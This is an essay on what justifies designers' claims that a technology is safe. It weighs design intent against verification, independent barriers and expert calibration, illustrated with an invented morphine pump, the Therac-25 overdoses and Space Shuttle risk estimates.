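# What entitles designers to confidence that a technology is safe: design intent, verification and independent checks

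## What a claim of safety says, and what could justify it

Before an aircraft, a medical device or a power station goes into use, its builders usually have to tell a regulator, a customer or the public that it is safe. Safety engineers work to make such claims true. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds for belief, deals with what entitles anyone to make them. Designers often justify the claim by saying that they designed the technology to be safe. Other people want test results, a mathematical proof or an independent inspector's signature. These grounds do not all support the claim equally well.

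In *Towards a Comprehensive Consideration of Epistemic Questions in Software System Safety*, Holloway of NASA and Johnson of the University of Glasgow held that the most important question about software on which lives depend is "How do we know the system is safe?" They began by distinguishing whether a system is safe from whether we think it is, two questions that people tend to confuse. The answers don't always match, because people trust some unsafe systems and distrust some safe ones. When they wrote in 2009, software had an excellent safety record in commercial aviation, but many experts complained that nobody had adequate means of assessing software safety.

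Experts had argued for years about what justifies a claim of safety, with little progress, and Holloway and Johnson suspected that the question was too big. A jury first asks smaller questions, such as whether the defendant was at the scene and had the means, before it decides on guilt. Holloway and Johnson's *Reducing Our Ignorance* similarly lists 21 smaller questions, such as how developers learn about the environment in which people will use a system, how they know that their safety requirements are sufficient, and how sure they need to be. Most of these questions make little sense until their terms are defined.

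### Safety, hazard, risk and reliability

Nothing that people use is free of all risk, so engineers define safety relative to a level of risk that people accept. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. The guide recommends avoiding the word "safe" where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because the public takes the word as a promise that nothing will go wrong.

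Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm in a stated use and environment. A designer who says only "it is safe" has not specified what risk is acceptable, in what use, or in what environment. The stated use must also cover more than the designer intended. ISO/IEC include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, including that of children and old people.

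Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when combined with the worst conditions in the environment. This definition is useful because designers cannot control the weather or a patient's health, but they can try to keep their system out of states in which bad weather or poor health would cause an accident.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Definitions and Terminology*, a handbook chapter on the vocabulary of safety, traces the idea to Abraham de Moivre, who defined risk as an expected value in 1711. The expected value is the sum of each possible harm's severity multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm with severity 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of a harm with severity 1,000 are equal risks, though few people would feel the same about them.

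People most often confuse safety with reliability, the probability that something does what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions. Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Her best-known example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced stray signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software followed its requirements in treating these signals as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines too early, so the spacecraft crashed although no part of it had failed.

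The lander as a whole was not reliable, since it did not land. Leveson's clearer example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Conversely, a machine that shuts itself down at the least sign of trouble may be safe even though its frequent stops make it unreliable.

### From the need to the running machine

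Between what people need and what a machine does lie several steps, and a claim of safety covers all of them. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, sets the steps out. Requirements describe the effect that a system should have on the world. The specification states what the system itself must do to bring that effect about, exactly enough for someone to check the system against it. The implementation is the actual hardware and software. Alongside all of these stand assumptions: whatever the designers take to be true of the world, including the other equipment that theirs has to work with. Confidence in the system then rests on four claims:

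1. The requirements satisfy what the customer intends.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions.
4. The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

Customers can want the wrong thing, so it makes sense to put the real need at the top of this chain, above anyone's intentions. Safety is also easy to lose further down the chain. Rushby observes that people often leave expectations such as "don't hurt me" unspoken, and that safety requirements seldom relate to why someone wants the system.

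Each link can fail while the others hold. In an invented example, a hospital infusion pump drips morphine into a patient's vein, and the patient can press a button for a small extra dose. The need is to relieve pain without stopping the patient's breathing. The requirement is that the patient gets the drug as the doctor ordered it and never more than an hourly limit, say 5 milligrams. The specification sets how far the motor pushes the syringe for each millilitre, how the pump enforces the hourly limit, and a ten-minute wait between button doses.

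The pump can meet its requirements and still be unsafe if the requirements miss a need. Suppose they limit the dose per hour but not per day. A patient with failing kidneys clears the drug slowly, so it builds up over a day and the patient stops breathing, even though the pump never exceeded the hourly limit.

An assumption about the world may also be false. The designers assumed that hospitals would fit syringes with an inner diameter of 20 millimetres, but this hospital has bought a cheaper make that measures 22. The motor pushes the plunger the intended distance. Because the volume delivered grows with the square of the diameter, the patient gets 21 per cent more morphine than the display shows.

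A specification can also fall short of a good requirement. Its writers had the pump compare the drip rate with the hourly limit whenever a nurse starts an infusion, but they forgot to count the button doses. The programmers followed the specification exactly, so the pump accepts a drip of 4 milligrams an hour, even though two presses of the button, at 1 milligram each, would bring the hour's total to 6 milligrams, which is over the limit.

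The remaining source of error is the code. To enforce the ten-minute wait, a programmer subtracts the clock time of the last dose from the clock time of the new request. This works when both times fall on the same day. But if a patient who had a dose at 23:58 presses the button at 00:01, the difference is minus 1,437 minutes. The program stores this as a huge positive number, so the pump gives a second dose after three minutes.

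The designers of all these pumps meant to build the same safe device, so nobody could tell from their intent whether a given pump had faults or what they were.

### Verification and validation

Engineers divide the checking of this chain into validation and verification. In Rushby's scheme, validation covers the match between requirements and intent and between assumptions and the world, while verification covers the steps from requirements to specification and from specification to implementation. Many projects keep requirements and specification in a single document, so from here on, verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specification captures what people need in real use.

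On these definitions, verification can find the midnight fault, but no amount of it will find the problems with the kidney patient, the wide syringe or the forgotten button doses, because in those cases the pump matches its specification. The two jobs also need different evidence. A specification and a program are both texts, so we can compare them mathematically. To learn what a hospital needs, somebody has to ask people and observe the wards.

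"Validated" has more than one sense, so a buyer needs to know which one the seller means. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, defines validation as confirming that a system meets its safety requirements specification. The handbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* reproduces this definition, under which the pump with no daily limit would pass. Many accidents involve software that meets its specification and then does the wrong thing in circumstances the specification does not cover, but according to the chapter, engineers have no word for such software.

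### Confident, justified and right

A designer may be confident in every link of the chain, but her confidence is justified only if she has good reasons for it, and even then the pump may be unsafe.

A person can be confident and have reasons, yet be right only by luck. Rushby borrows an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that shows two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet it could easily have been false. Similarly, suppose the pump's maker tests one version of the software but ships another by mistake, and the shipped version happens to have no faults. The company's claim is true and it has a folder of test results, but the results are for a different program. Philosophers had long equated knowledge with justified true belief, and cases like Alice's, especially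 those Edmund Gettier published in 1963, set off a long dispute over what else knowledge requires.

Rushby adopts one answer from that dispute, indefeasibility, for safety work. A belief is indefeasible when the people who hold it have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their minds. He concedes that the realistic version is weaker and requires only that they cannot imagine any such information. The standard is therefore limited by their imagination, which is presumably why he also wants several reviewers with different points of view to challenge the argument before anyone relies on it.

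Confidence also comes in degrees. Holloway and Johnson suggest a scale on which to "believe" a system is safe means to consider it more likely than not, to "think" so means to consider it very likely, and to "know" so means to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt or better. They want people to know, in this sense, that a system is safe when lives depend on it. They add that a person at any point on the scale may be mistaken.

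### What entitlement means

Philosophers also speak of entitlement, a right to hold a belief without having evidence to offer for it. For example, someone who sees an apple on the table is entitled to believe it is there without first producing a theory of vision. Several philosophers defend the idea, but they mean different things by it.

Tyler Burge bases the right on a reliable capacity. Eyesight works well in normal conditions, so a person may rely on it without being able to say why, as long as she has no reason for doubt. *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* (Graham and Pedersen, 2020) quotes his first formulation, in which entitlements are warrants that the believer need not understand or even have access to. Burge has since changed that formulation substantially. Fred Dretske bases the right on having no choice: "We have a right to accept what we are powerless to reject" (quoted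 in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Entitlement*). The right lapses if a responsible person would have avoided the belief.

Crispin Wright's work on entitlement addresses scepticism. His motto in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014) is Wittgenstein's remark that the hinges must stay put if the door is to turn. On his account, people may trust without evidence that there is a material world or that nature has regularities, because if they could not, nothing would count as evidence for anything else. Graham and Pedersen insist that Wright and Burge are pursuing different projects, even though both use the word "entitlement".

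None of this does much to justify a designer's confidence. People can doubt that a pump is safe, and its safety is not a hinge on which all inquiry depends, since anyone can put the pump on a bench and measure its output. Burge's version comes closest, because if designers had a reliable capacity for judging their own work, perhaps they could trust it as people trust their eyes. But it would take evidence to show whether they have that capacity.

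An objection to Dretske fits the designer's position better than any of the three theories. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Williams argued that if contrary evidence can cancel a believer's right to a belief, the believer also has a duty to answer appropriate challenges to it. Designers make their claims to people who may get hurt if the claims are false, and those people can reasonably be expected to ask for the grounds. From here on, "entitled" will therefore mean that the grounds designers actually have give them the epistemic right to hold a claim of safety, and they should be able to explain those grounds.

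### How much justification is enough

A claim of safety needs stronger grounds when more harm would result from its being false. Suppose a device brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *L* if it is not, and that *p* is the probability, on the evidence, that it is safe. The expected benefit of using it exceeds the expected loss only if *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*). The designer must therefore be more than 90 per cent sure that the device is safe if the loss is nine times the benefit, and more than 99.9 per cent sure if it is 999 times the benefit. A test report that is ample for a coffee machine may be far too weak to support the same claim about a morphine pump.

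Rules for aircraft software follow the same logic. Rushby gives the counts from DO-178C, the civil aviation industry's software guidelines. If a software failure would be minor, developers must meet 26 objectives, and people independent of them must do the checking for 5. For major failures the numbers are 62 and 8, and for catastrophic ones they are 71 and 33. Moving from major to catastrophic therefore adds only 9 objectives but requires independent checking for 25 more. This is evidence of what a careful industry does when the stakes go up, but not of how much each objective contributes. As Rushby admits, committees chose the objectives, and nobody has a good account of why they work.

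The arithmetic above leaves out who bears the loss. A test pilot knows she is taking a risk and has some say in it, whereas a sedated patient chose neither the pump nor its maker. Rushby notes that public tolerance of risk does not follow the number of deaths. At the time he wrote, road accidents killed about 35,000 people in the United States in a typical year, while aeroplane crashes and nuclear accidents killed none. Dread seems to matter more, and people dread risks that could harm many at once, that they did not choose or that they cannot control.

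Bad statistics surely explain some of this, but there is also a sounder reason for choice to matter: although a person may risk her own life on a hunch, she owes a justification to anyone else whose life she risks. A designer's private conviction cannot serve as that justification, because the patient cannot inspect it. The duty is greater still towards the people ISO/IEC call vulnerable consumers, who often cannot understand the hazard at all.

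Engineers cannot settle on their own how much risk is acceptable. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) use the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-scientific" for this question, meaning that it raises moral and political issues on which engineers can inform a decision but not give the definitive answer. Engineers are qualified to judge whether a pump gives a double dose once in ten million uses, but calling the pump safe also implies that this rate is acceptable, and their expertise gives them no special standing on that question.

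### The grounds on offer

A maker of infusion pumps defending that last claim could appeal to design intent, meaning what the designers meant the pump to do and to avoid, as they or their documents state it. The maker could also cite the designers' own estimates of how likely the pump is to fail, the results of tests, and the record of pumps already used in hospitals. Another option is engineering analysis, in which people reason through the hazards one by one and often set out the result as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. The maker could also appeal to formal proof that the software meets its specification, or to independent oversight, in which someone the company does not control checks the work and can refuse to approve it.

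Experts disagree about how to weigh different kinds of evidence for safety against one another. Holloway and Johnson left open, for example, how much a proof about a model of one part of a system adds to confidence, compared with extensive testing of the whole. Experts are even more sharply divided over compliance with published standards, which regulators often rely on. Holloway and Johnson wrote that if you ask how much confidence a system deserves for meeting any particular standard, you can probably find one respected expert who answers "None at all" and another who answers "Beyond a reasonable doubt".

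## "We designed it to be safe": the argument from design intent

Design intent is the cheapest of these grounds. The makers of a pump need no laboratory and no inspector to tell a hospital that they designed it to be safe. Many people still find the statement reassuring, and the reasoning behind it probably goes something like this:

1. The designers know what they intended the device to be like.
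2. They intended it to be safe.
3. A device has the properties that its designers intended it to have.
4. So the device is safe, and the designers know that it is.

The conclusion follows if the designers know all three premises to be true, so everything depends on whether they do.

### Testing the premises

The first premise can fail even though a person normally knows what she is trying to do, because "the designers" of a modern device may be dozens of people who worked on it over many years, some of whom have since left. Suppose one engineer set the pump's ten-minute wait between button doses to protect patients and never wrote down why. Years later, a colleague who thinks the wait was there to spare the motor shortens it. By then, nobody at the company knows what the wait was intended to do. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) recommend that designers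 record the reasons for their decisions so that nobody accidentally undoes them in a later version.

The second premise is true of almost every designer, but it is vague. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) asks what a design is supposed to be safe against, using bridges as an example. If a bridge collapses, people hold its engineers responsible. People also climb on the arches, throw things at passing ships and jump to their deaths, but engineers traditionally aren't held responsible for most of this. They can therefore truthfully claim to have designed a safe bridge and mean only that it won't collapse.

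The phrase "safe by design" has the same weakness. Van de Poel and Robaey (2017), in *Safe-by-Design*, distinguish three meanings: that the designers assessed the risks during design, that they built in measures against those risks, or that the finished technology carries no risk at all. They consider the third impossible. A seller who has done only the first can use the phrase honestly, but a buyer may well take it to mean the third.

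Designers also cannot aim to prevent a harm they have not thought of. A general wish that nobody gets hurt covers every hazard, but it doesn't help an engineer choose a valve. Van de Poel and Robaey give the example of sunscreens containing titanium dioxide nanoparticles, which damaged prefabricated steel roofs when construction workers wearing them sweated onto the steel. Presumably no chemist had tried to make a sunscreen that was safe for roofs. Software has the same problem on a larger scale. Leveson and Turner trace most computer-related accidents to faults in the requirements, not in the code.

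The third premise is false as stated. The designers of the faulty pumps described earlier all had the same good intentions. Developers of AI models have even less reason to rely on the premise, because they train their systems instead of writing them. But philosophers have defended a similar but more careful premise, which is the argument's best defense.

### What makers know

According to an old tradition, makers know their products in a way that observers cannot. The philosopher Giambattista Vico argued in 1710 that the true and the made are the same. He thought that only God, who made nature, fully understands it, while people can fully understand what they make themselves, such as mathematics.

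Elizabeth Anscombe gave the idea a more modest form in her book *Intention* (1957). Someone opening a window on purpose knows what she is doing without having to watch her hands. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. A designer seems to have something like it. She knows, without having to take the pump apart, that the button is there to give the patient an extra dose.

An example from Anscombe also shows the limit of this knowledge. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man takes margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. A design intention is like the shopping list, but a claim that the finished pump is safe is like the detective's record. The claim is false if the pump is unsafe, whatever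 the designers intended, so they can't prove it by citing their intentions.

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, argues that the makers of a kind of artifact can't be massively wrong about what counts as one, because their shared idea of it settles the matter. Everyone could be mistaken about the nature of gold, which doesn't depend on what people believe. But something is a toaster only if somebody set out to make one, with some idea of what a toaster is, and largely succeeded. This protection from error is strongest for kinds whose makers all work to a single concept, such as double-breasted waistcoats, and weaker for kinds like bottles, which have changed a lot over time.

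The word "largely" matters because a seriously flawed object can still be the kind of thing its maker intended. In one of Thomasson's examples, a potter tries to make a cup. If the wheel flings wet clay all over the walls, there is no cup, but if the result is roughly cup-shaped with a gap that lets the liquid out, the potter has made a bad cup. By the same reasoning, a pump that sometimes gives a fatal dose is still an infusion pump. Its makers were right about what kind of thing they had made, even though it is unsafe.

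A designer might try to avoid this problem by making safety part of the definition. Suppose the company defines a new product, the "overdose-proof pump", as a pump that cannot give an overdose. On Thomasson's view, the company can't be badly wrong about what an overdose-proof pump is supposed to be, but it can be wrong about whether the pumps in its warehouse meet that definition. A pump that sometimes gives an overdose might even count as a defective overdose-proof pump, just as the leaky cup is still a cup. Whether a particular pump meets the definition depends on how well the company succeeded in making it, which is what the hospital wanted to know.

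Thomasson herself limits this privilege. Physical things may determine an artefact's weight, flammability and chemical properties regardless of what anyone believes, and people have to discover an artefact's effects, such as what the printing press did to religion in Europe. The same is true of safety, which depends on facts such as how morphine affects a sick person's breathing and how a motor behaves after five years of use. Other philosophers think that even Thomasson grants makers too much. Koslicki (2018), in *Artifacts*, argues that views like hers are open to the charge of exaggerating the power of human intentions. If Koslicki is right, the argument from intent loses some of its best support, but it doesn't establish safety either way.

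The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas suggest another source of authority. On their account, designing consists largely of working out a use plan, a series of actions for reaching a goal with the artefact, and passing it on to users. For the pump, the plan would be to load the syringe, connect the line, set the rate and hand the patient the button. Designers know this plan better than anyone else, so users have good reason to read the manual.

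People don't always use a technology as its designers expect, and Van de Poel and Robaey call the resulting uncertainty "indeterminacy". Some unexpected uses are reactions to the safety measures themselves. Hansson cites evidence that drivers whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later. He doubts that anyone can put a meaningful probability on how people will respond to a new and untested design. If he is right, its designers can't predict that response from their own intentions.

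### How much the intention is worth as evidence

Evidence can be good without being proof. We can measure how good it is with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new information. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 new medical devices are safe. A hospital that picks one at random should be 70 per cent confident that it is safe. Suppose also that designers intended 99 per cent of the safe devices and 95 per cent of the unsafe ones to be safe, which makes 693 safe devices and 285 unsafe ones. If the hospital learns that its device is one of these 978, its confidence should rise only to 693/978, or about 71 per cent.

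The designers of the other 22 devices did not intend them to be safe, and only 7 of those devices are safe. Learning that a device's designers lacked this intention therefore reduces the probability that it is safe from 70 per cent to about 32 per cent. Nearly all designers intend their products to be safe, so the intention is weak evidence of safety. Its absence is strong evidence against safety because it is much more common among unsafe products. A hospital that discovers its pump began as a trade-fair demonstrator, which nobody meant to connect to a patient, should take this far more seriously than any assurance in the brochure.

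The result depends on who is in the market. If only 40 per cent of the unsafe devices came from people who intended safety, perhaps because the trade was full of counterfeiters, learning that the maker intended safety would raise the probability that a device is safe to about 85 per cent. But counterfeiters can also print "designed for safety" on the box, so a buyer usually learns only that the maker claims this intention, which is weaker evidence than the intention itself.

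A fact about the device can be stronger evidence of safety than its designers' intentions. Suppose that 90 per cent of the safe devices and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones have a mechanical cut-off that works without the software. Finding one would raise the probability of safety from 70 to 87.5 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but the reason for the difference is general. A feature is good evidence of safety to the extent that unsafe products lack it, and designers intend nearly all products to be safe, including the unsafe ones.

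### From a wish to something that others can check

Designers have useful knowledge about their product, so the pump's makers should give the hospital more than an assurance that it is safe. They can explain why they chose a ten-minute wait between doses, so that a doctor can object that ten minutes is too short for a patient with failing kidneys. They can also state the design's limits, for example that the displayed dose is correct only for syringes 20 millimetres across. Only the designers could have given that warning early, and it would have prevented one of the accidents described above.

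They can also point to particular features. Hansson lists four practices that engineers in many fields use to make designs safe. The first is inherently safe design, removing a hazard instead of containing it, for example by building with materials that don't burn instead of keeping flammable ones cool. If the pump's cartridge holds only 5 milligrams of morphine, no software error can make the pump deliver 6, and anyone can confirm how much the cartridge holds.

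According to van de Poel and Robaey, synthetic biologists also use "inherent safety" more loosely, to describe safeguards built into modified organisms, such as "kill switches" that stop a cell from functioning. These safeguards control the hazard without removing it. Van de Poel and Robaey report an estimate that one cell in a million escapes such mechanisms, and mutation can disable them, so a buyer should ask which kind of inherent safety the seller means.

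Hansson's second practice is to leave a reserve of strength. With a safety factor of 2, engineers design a bridge to carry twice the greatest load they expect. The reserve guards against heavier loads and poorer materials than they foresaw, and also against imperfect theories, unknown ways of failing and human error. Hansson remarks that it's hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is mistaken, which is why engineers add a margin from outside it. The argument from intent includes no comparable allowance for error.

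The third practice is negative feedback, in which the system shuts itself down when something goes wrong. A dead man's handle, for example, stops a train if the driver falls asleep. The fourth is to arrange several barriers so that each still works if the one before it fails. In the pump, these might be a dose limit in the software, a mechanical stop on the plunger, and a nurse with an antidote. An inspector can test whether the barriers are independent by switching off the software and checking whether the mechanical stop still works.

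Barriers matter most when designers are confident. The *Titanic* had a hull with sixteen watertight compartments, any four of which could supposedly flood without danger, so the owners provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson imagines a modern shipbuilder with a much better case for leaving lifeboats out, a risk analysis showing that a new ship almost certainly won't sink and that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life they were expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster. This reasoning can't require every conceivable safeguard, because no ship could ever be finished, but it is a sound reason not to remove one barrier just because designers are confident in another.

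### The Therac-25

In the early 1980s, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned corporation, did remove one when it built the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons, or convert a beam roughly a hundred times stronger into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in place, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

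The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that keep a machine from running in a dangerous state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of the protection. According to Leveson and Turner, a single programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from code for the older Therac-6 and reusing some Therac-20 routines. On both older machines, the hardware could work without the computer, which only added convenience. Whoever wrote the older routines therefore had little reason to intend them to keep a patient safe on their own. This is the informative case from the Bayesian example, in which the intention is missing, but AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 code.

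In March 1983 AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained. Without justifying either figure, they put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and the probability that it would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹.

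Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25 machines, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. The first was a woman in Marietta, Georgia, who told the technician "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out, and three days later the company's engineers told him that it could not. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A typical treatment dose is about 200.

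The second accident happened seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position. It changed how the machine read the switches and told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But in its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company admitted that it could only suspect the cause. Leveson and Turner think the software was probably to blame. The clinic's consultant recommended a separate device to check the turntable, and the Canadian radiation authority also asked for one, but AECL didn't install it then.

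The claimed safety improvement also made it harder to trace an injury to the Therac-25. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. Staff looking for a cause even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They also asked AECL, which sent two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault, given an improvement of five orders of magnitude.

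Anyone who believed that the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy was 10⁻¹¹ would have been right to dismiss the burns. Suppose such a burn is a million times more likely if the computer has selected the wrong energy than if it has not. A burn would then raise the probability of a wrong energy to only about one in 100,000. Designers that confident in their machine will explain away almost any injury it causes.

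In March 1986 a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, gave a man an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second instead of the prescribed 180. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the error, and reportedly told the hospital that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April, and four days later it burned another man in the same way. Both men died of their injuries. An operator involved in one of the Therac-25 overdoses testified that she had heard of "so many safety mechanisms" in her training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

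The Tyler hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out what had happened with the help of the operator who had treated both men. She had typed "x" for X-rays by habit, noticed the mistake, and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during most of that time the software failed to register changes. If she finished her correction within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the position for electrons while the beam kept its settings for X-rays. Slow typists never triggered the fault, which helps to explain why AECL's engineers couldn't find it.

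The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, a physicist had noticed that fuses and breakers kept tripping whenever a new class of students began practising on the Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the students' odd ways of editing the treatment settings. The machine's protective circuits had shut off the beam each time, so the error was only a nuisance. AECL was involved in both machines, and its people presumably wanted both to be safe, but the Therac-25 lacked these hardware protections.

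The last of the six accidents, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a separate error. The software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable. The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. An operator happened to press a button at that moment, and a patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died that April from complications related to the overdose.

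*Medical Devices*, a later account of the case, notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents and that Leveson and Turner had to infer much about AECL's methods from letters and lawsuits. Still, nothing they report suggests that anyone at AECL wanted an unsafe machine, and they regard the company's mistakes as fairly common in the industry.

Under pressure from the FDA and the hospitals, AECL eventually agreed to add a separate sensor for the turntable and hardware that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote afterwards that his agency could not be certain that no software errors remained. But he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe if another error appeared.

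## How well designers predict the failures of their own work

AECL's analysts were making a forecast when they put the chance of a wrong beam energy at one in a hundred billion. A hospital that is given such an estimate can't redo the designer's reasoning, but it can ask how often her earlier estimates were right.

Calibration is the usual measure of how well designers predict failures. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Suppose an engineer gives each of 200 valves a 5 per cent chance of leaking within a year. She is well calibrated if about 10 leak and overconfident if 40 do, although no single valve could show which. Calibration also applies to ranges. If she estimates a range for the strength of each of many beams, and gives each range a 50 per cent chance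 of containing the true strength, about half of them should contain it.

Nobody can check the accuracy of a designer who says only that a failure is "extremely unlikely". *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that we can't know how good an expert's judgement is unless she states her confidence explicitly and someone compares it with experience. Even a numerical estimate is hard to check when failures are rare, since a thousand safe uses are little evidence for or against an estimate of one in a million. The best evidence therefore comes from a machine that failed more often than its owners expected, and from easier questions with known answers.

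### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing everyone on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman collected estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that if management was right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA's director of Shuttle operations later told the Los Angeles Times, in *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, that the agency's official estimate before the accident had been 1 in 10,000.

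NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, or about one in 68 flights. If the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39 per cent. At management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The record shows that management's estimate was far too low, though it is too short to show whether the engineers' figure was exactly right.

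NASA later used 30 years of flight experience and its latest risk model to calculate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at important points in its history (Hamlin, 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A news report on the space-history website collectSPACE instead gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was *Challenger*'s final flight. If these figures are right, even the working engineers were too optimistic by a factor of about ten, and management by a factor of about ten thousand.

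The reconstruction is itself an estimate made with hindsight. By collectSPACE's figures, NASA had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last without losing a Shuttle. So either NASA was lucky or the reconstruction somewhat overstates the risk. In either case, the figure of 1 in 100,000 was too optimistic.

Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, even as NASA gained experience, because nobody had dealt with the main sources of risk. It fell substantially only after accidents had made those sources obvious.

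### What happens when experts give ranges

Engineers can be overconfident even about ordinary quantities in their field, which are easier to estimate than the chance of a disaster. In the 1970s, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialise in soil and foundations, to predict the height at which an embankment would make the clay beneath it give way. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the right answer. The measured value was 18.7 feet, which was outside all seven ranges.

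If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of seven misses would have been 1 in 128. But they presumably used similar data and methods, so they may all have made the same mistake. The experiment also covered only one embankment. It is persuasive mainly because it fits a wider pattern. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a blog post, quotes a study by Alpert and Raiffa in which twice as many true values fell outside people's 50 per cent ranges as inside them. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that people's 90 per cent ranges typically contain the truth only about half the time, and that earlier studies disagreed about whether experts do better than novices.

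A study by Roger Cooke is closer to the Shuttle's case. He asked ten experts eight questions each about the reliability of space systems. Cooke knew the answers but the experts did not, so they gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true values. About 8 of the 80 ranges should have missed the true value, but 35 did.

Unlike these people, physicists routinely judge their own work, because they publish each measurement with an estimate of its likely error. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared such estimates with the errors discovered later and found that physicists had consistently understated them. In one set of 27 measurements, ranges that should have missed the true value 2 per cent of the time missed it 11 per cent of the time.

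Physicists can measure random scatter by repeating an experiment, but repetition won't reveal that an instrument always reads slightly high. They have to use their judgement to allow for errors of that kind. Similarly, a designer can see how much her test results vary, but she has to guess what might be wrong with all of them.

More recent research has mostly tested other professions. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found the officials "overwhelmingly overconfident". Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. These officials don't design technology, so the study supports conclusions about engineers only by analogy. The *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), a survey of risk analysis in geotechnical engineering, lists overconfidence among the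 systematic errors of experts, but bases this on psychological research, not a new test of engineers.

Some experts are very well calibrated. When Murphy and Winkler checked 17,514 rain forecasts by professional forecasters in Chicago, the stated probabilities matched the frequency of rain almost perfectly. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day, soon learn whether they were right, and are rewarded for accuracy. The designer of a new infusion pump may work on a handful of pumps in her career and wait years to hear of a serious failure, so she could have had almost no practice at predicting failures, however intelligent and conscientious she is.

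### Failures nobody imagined

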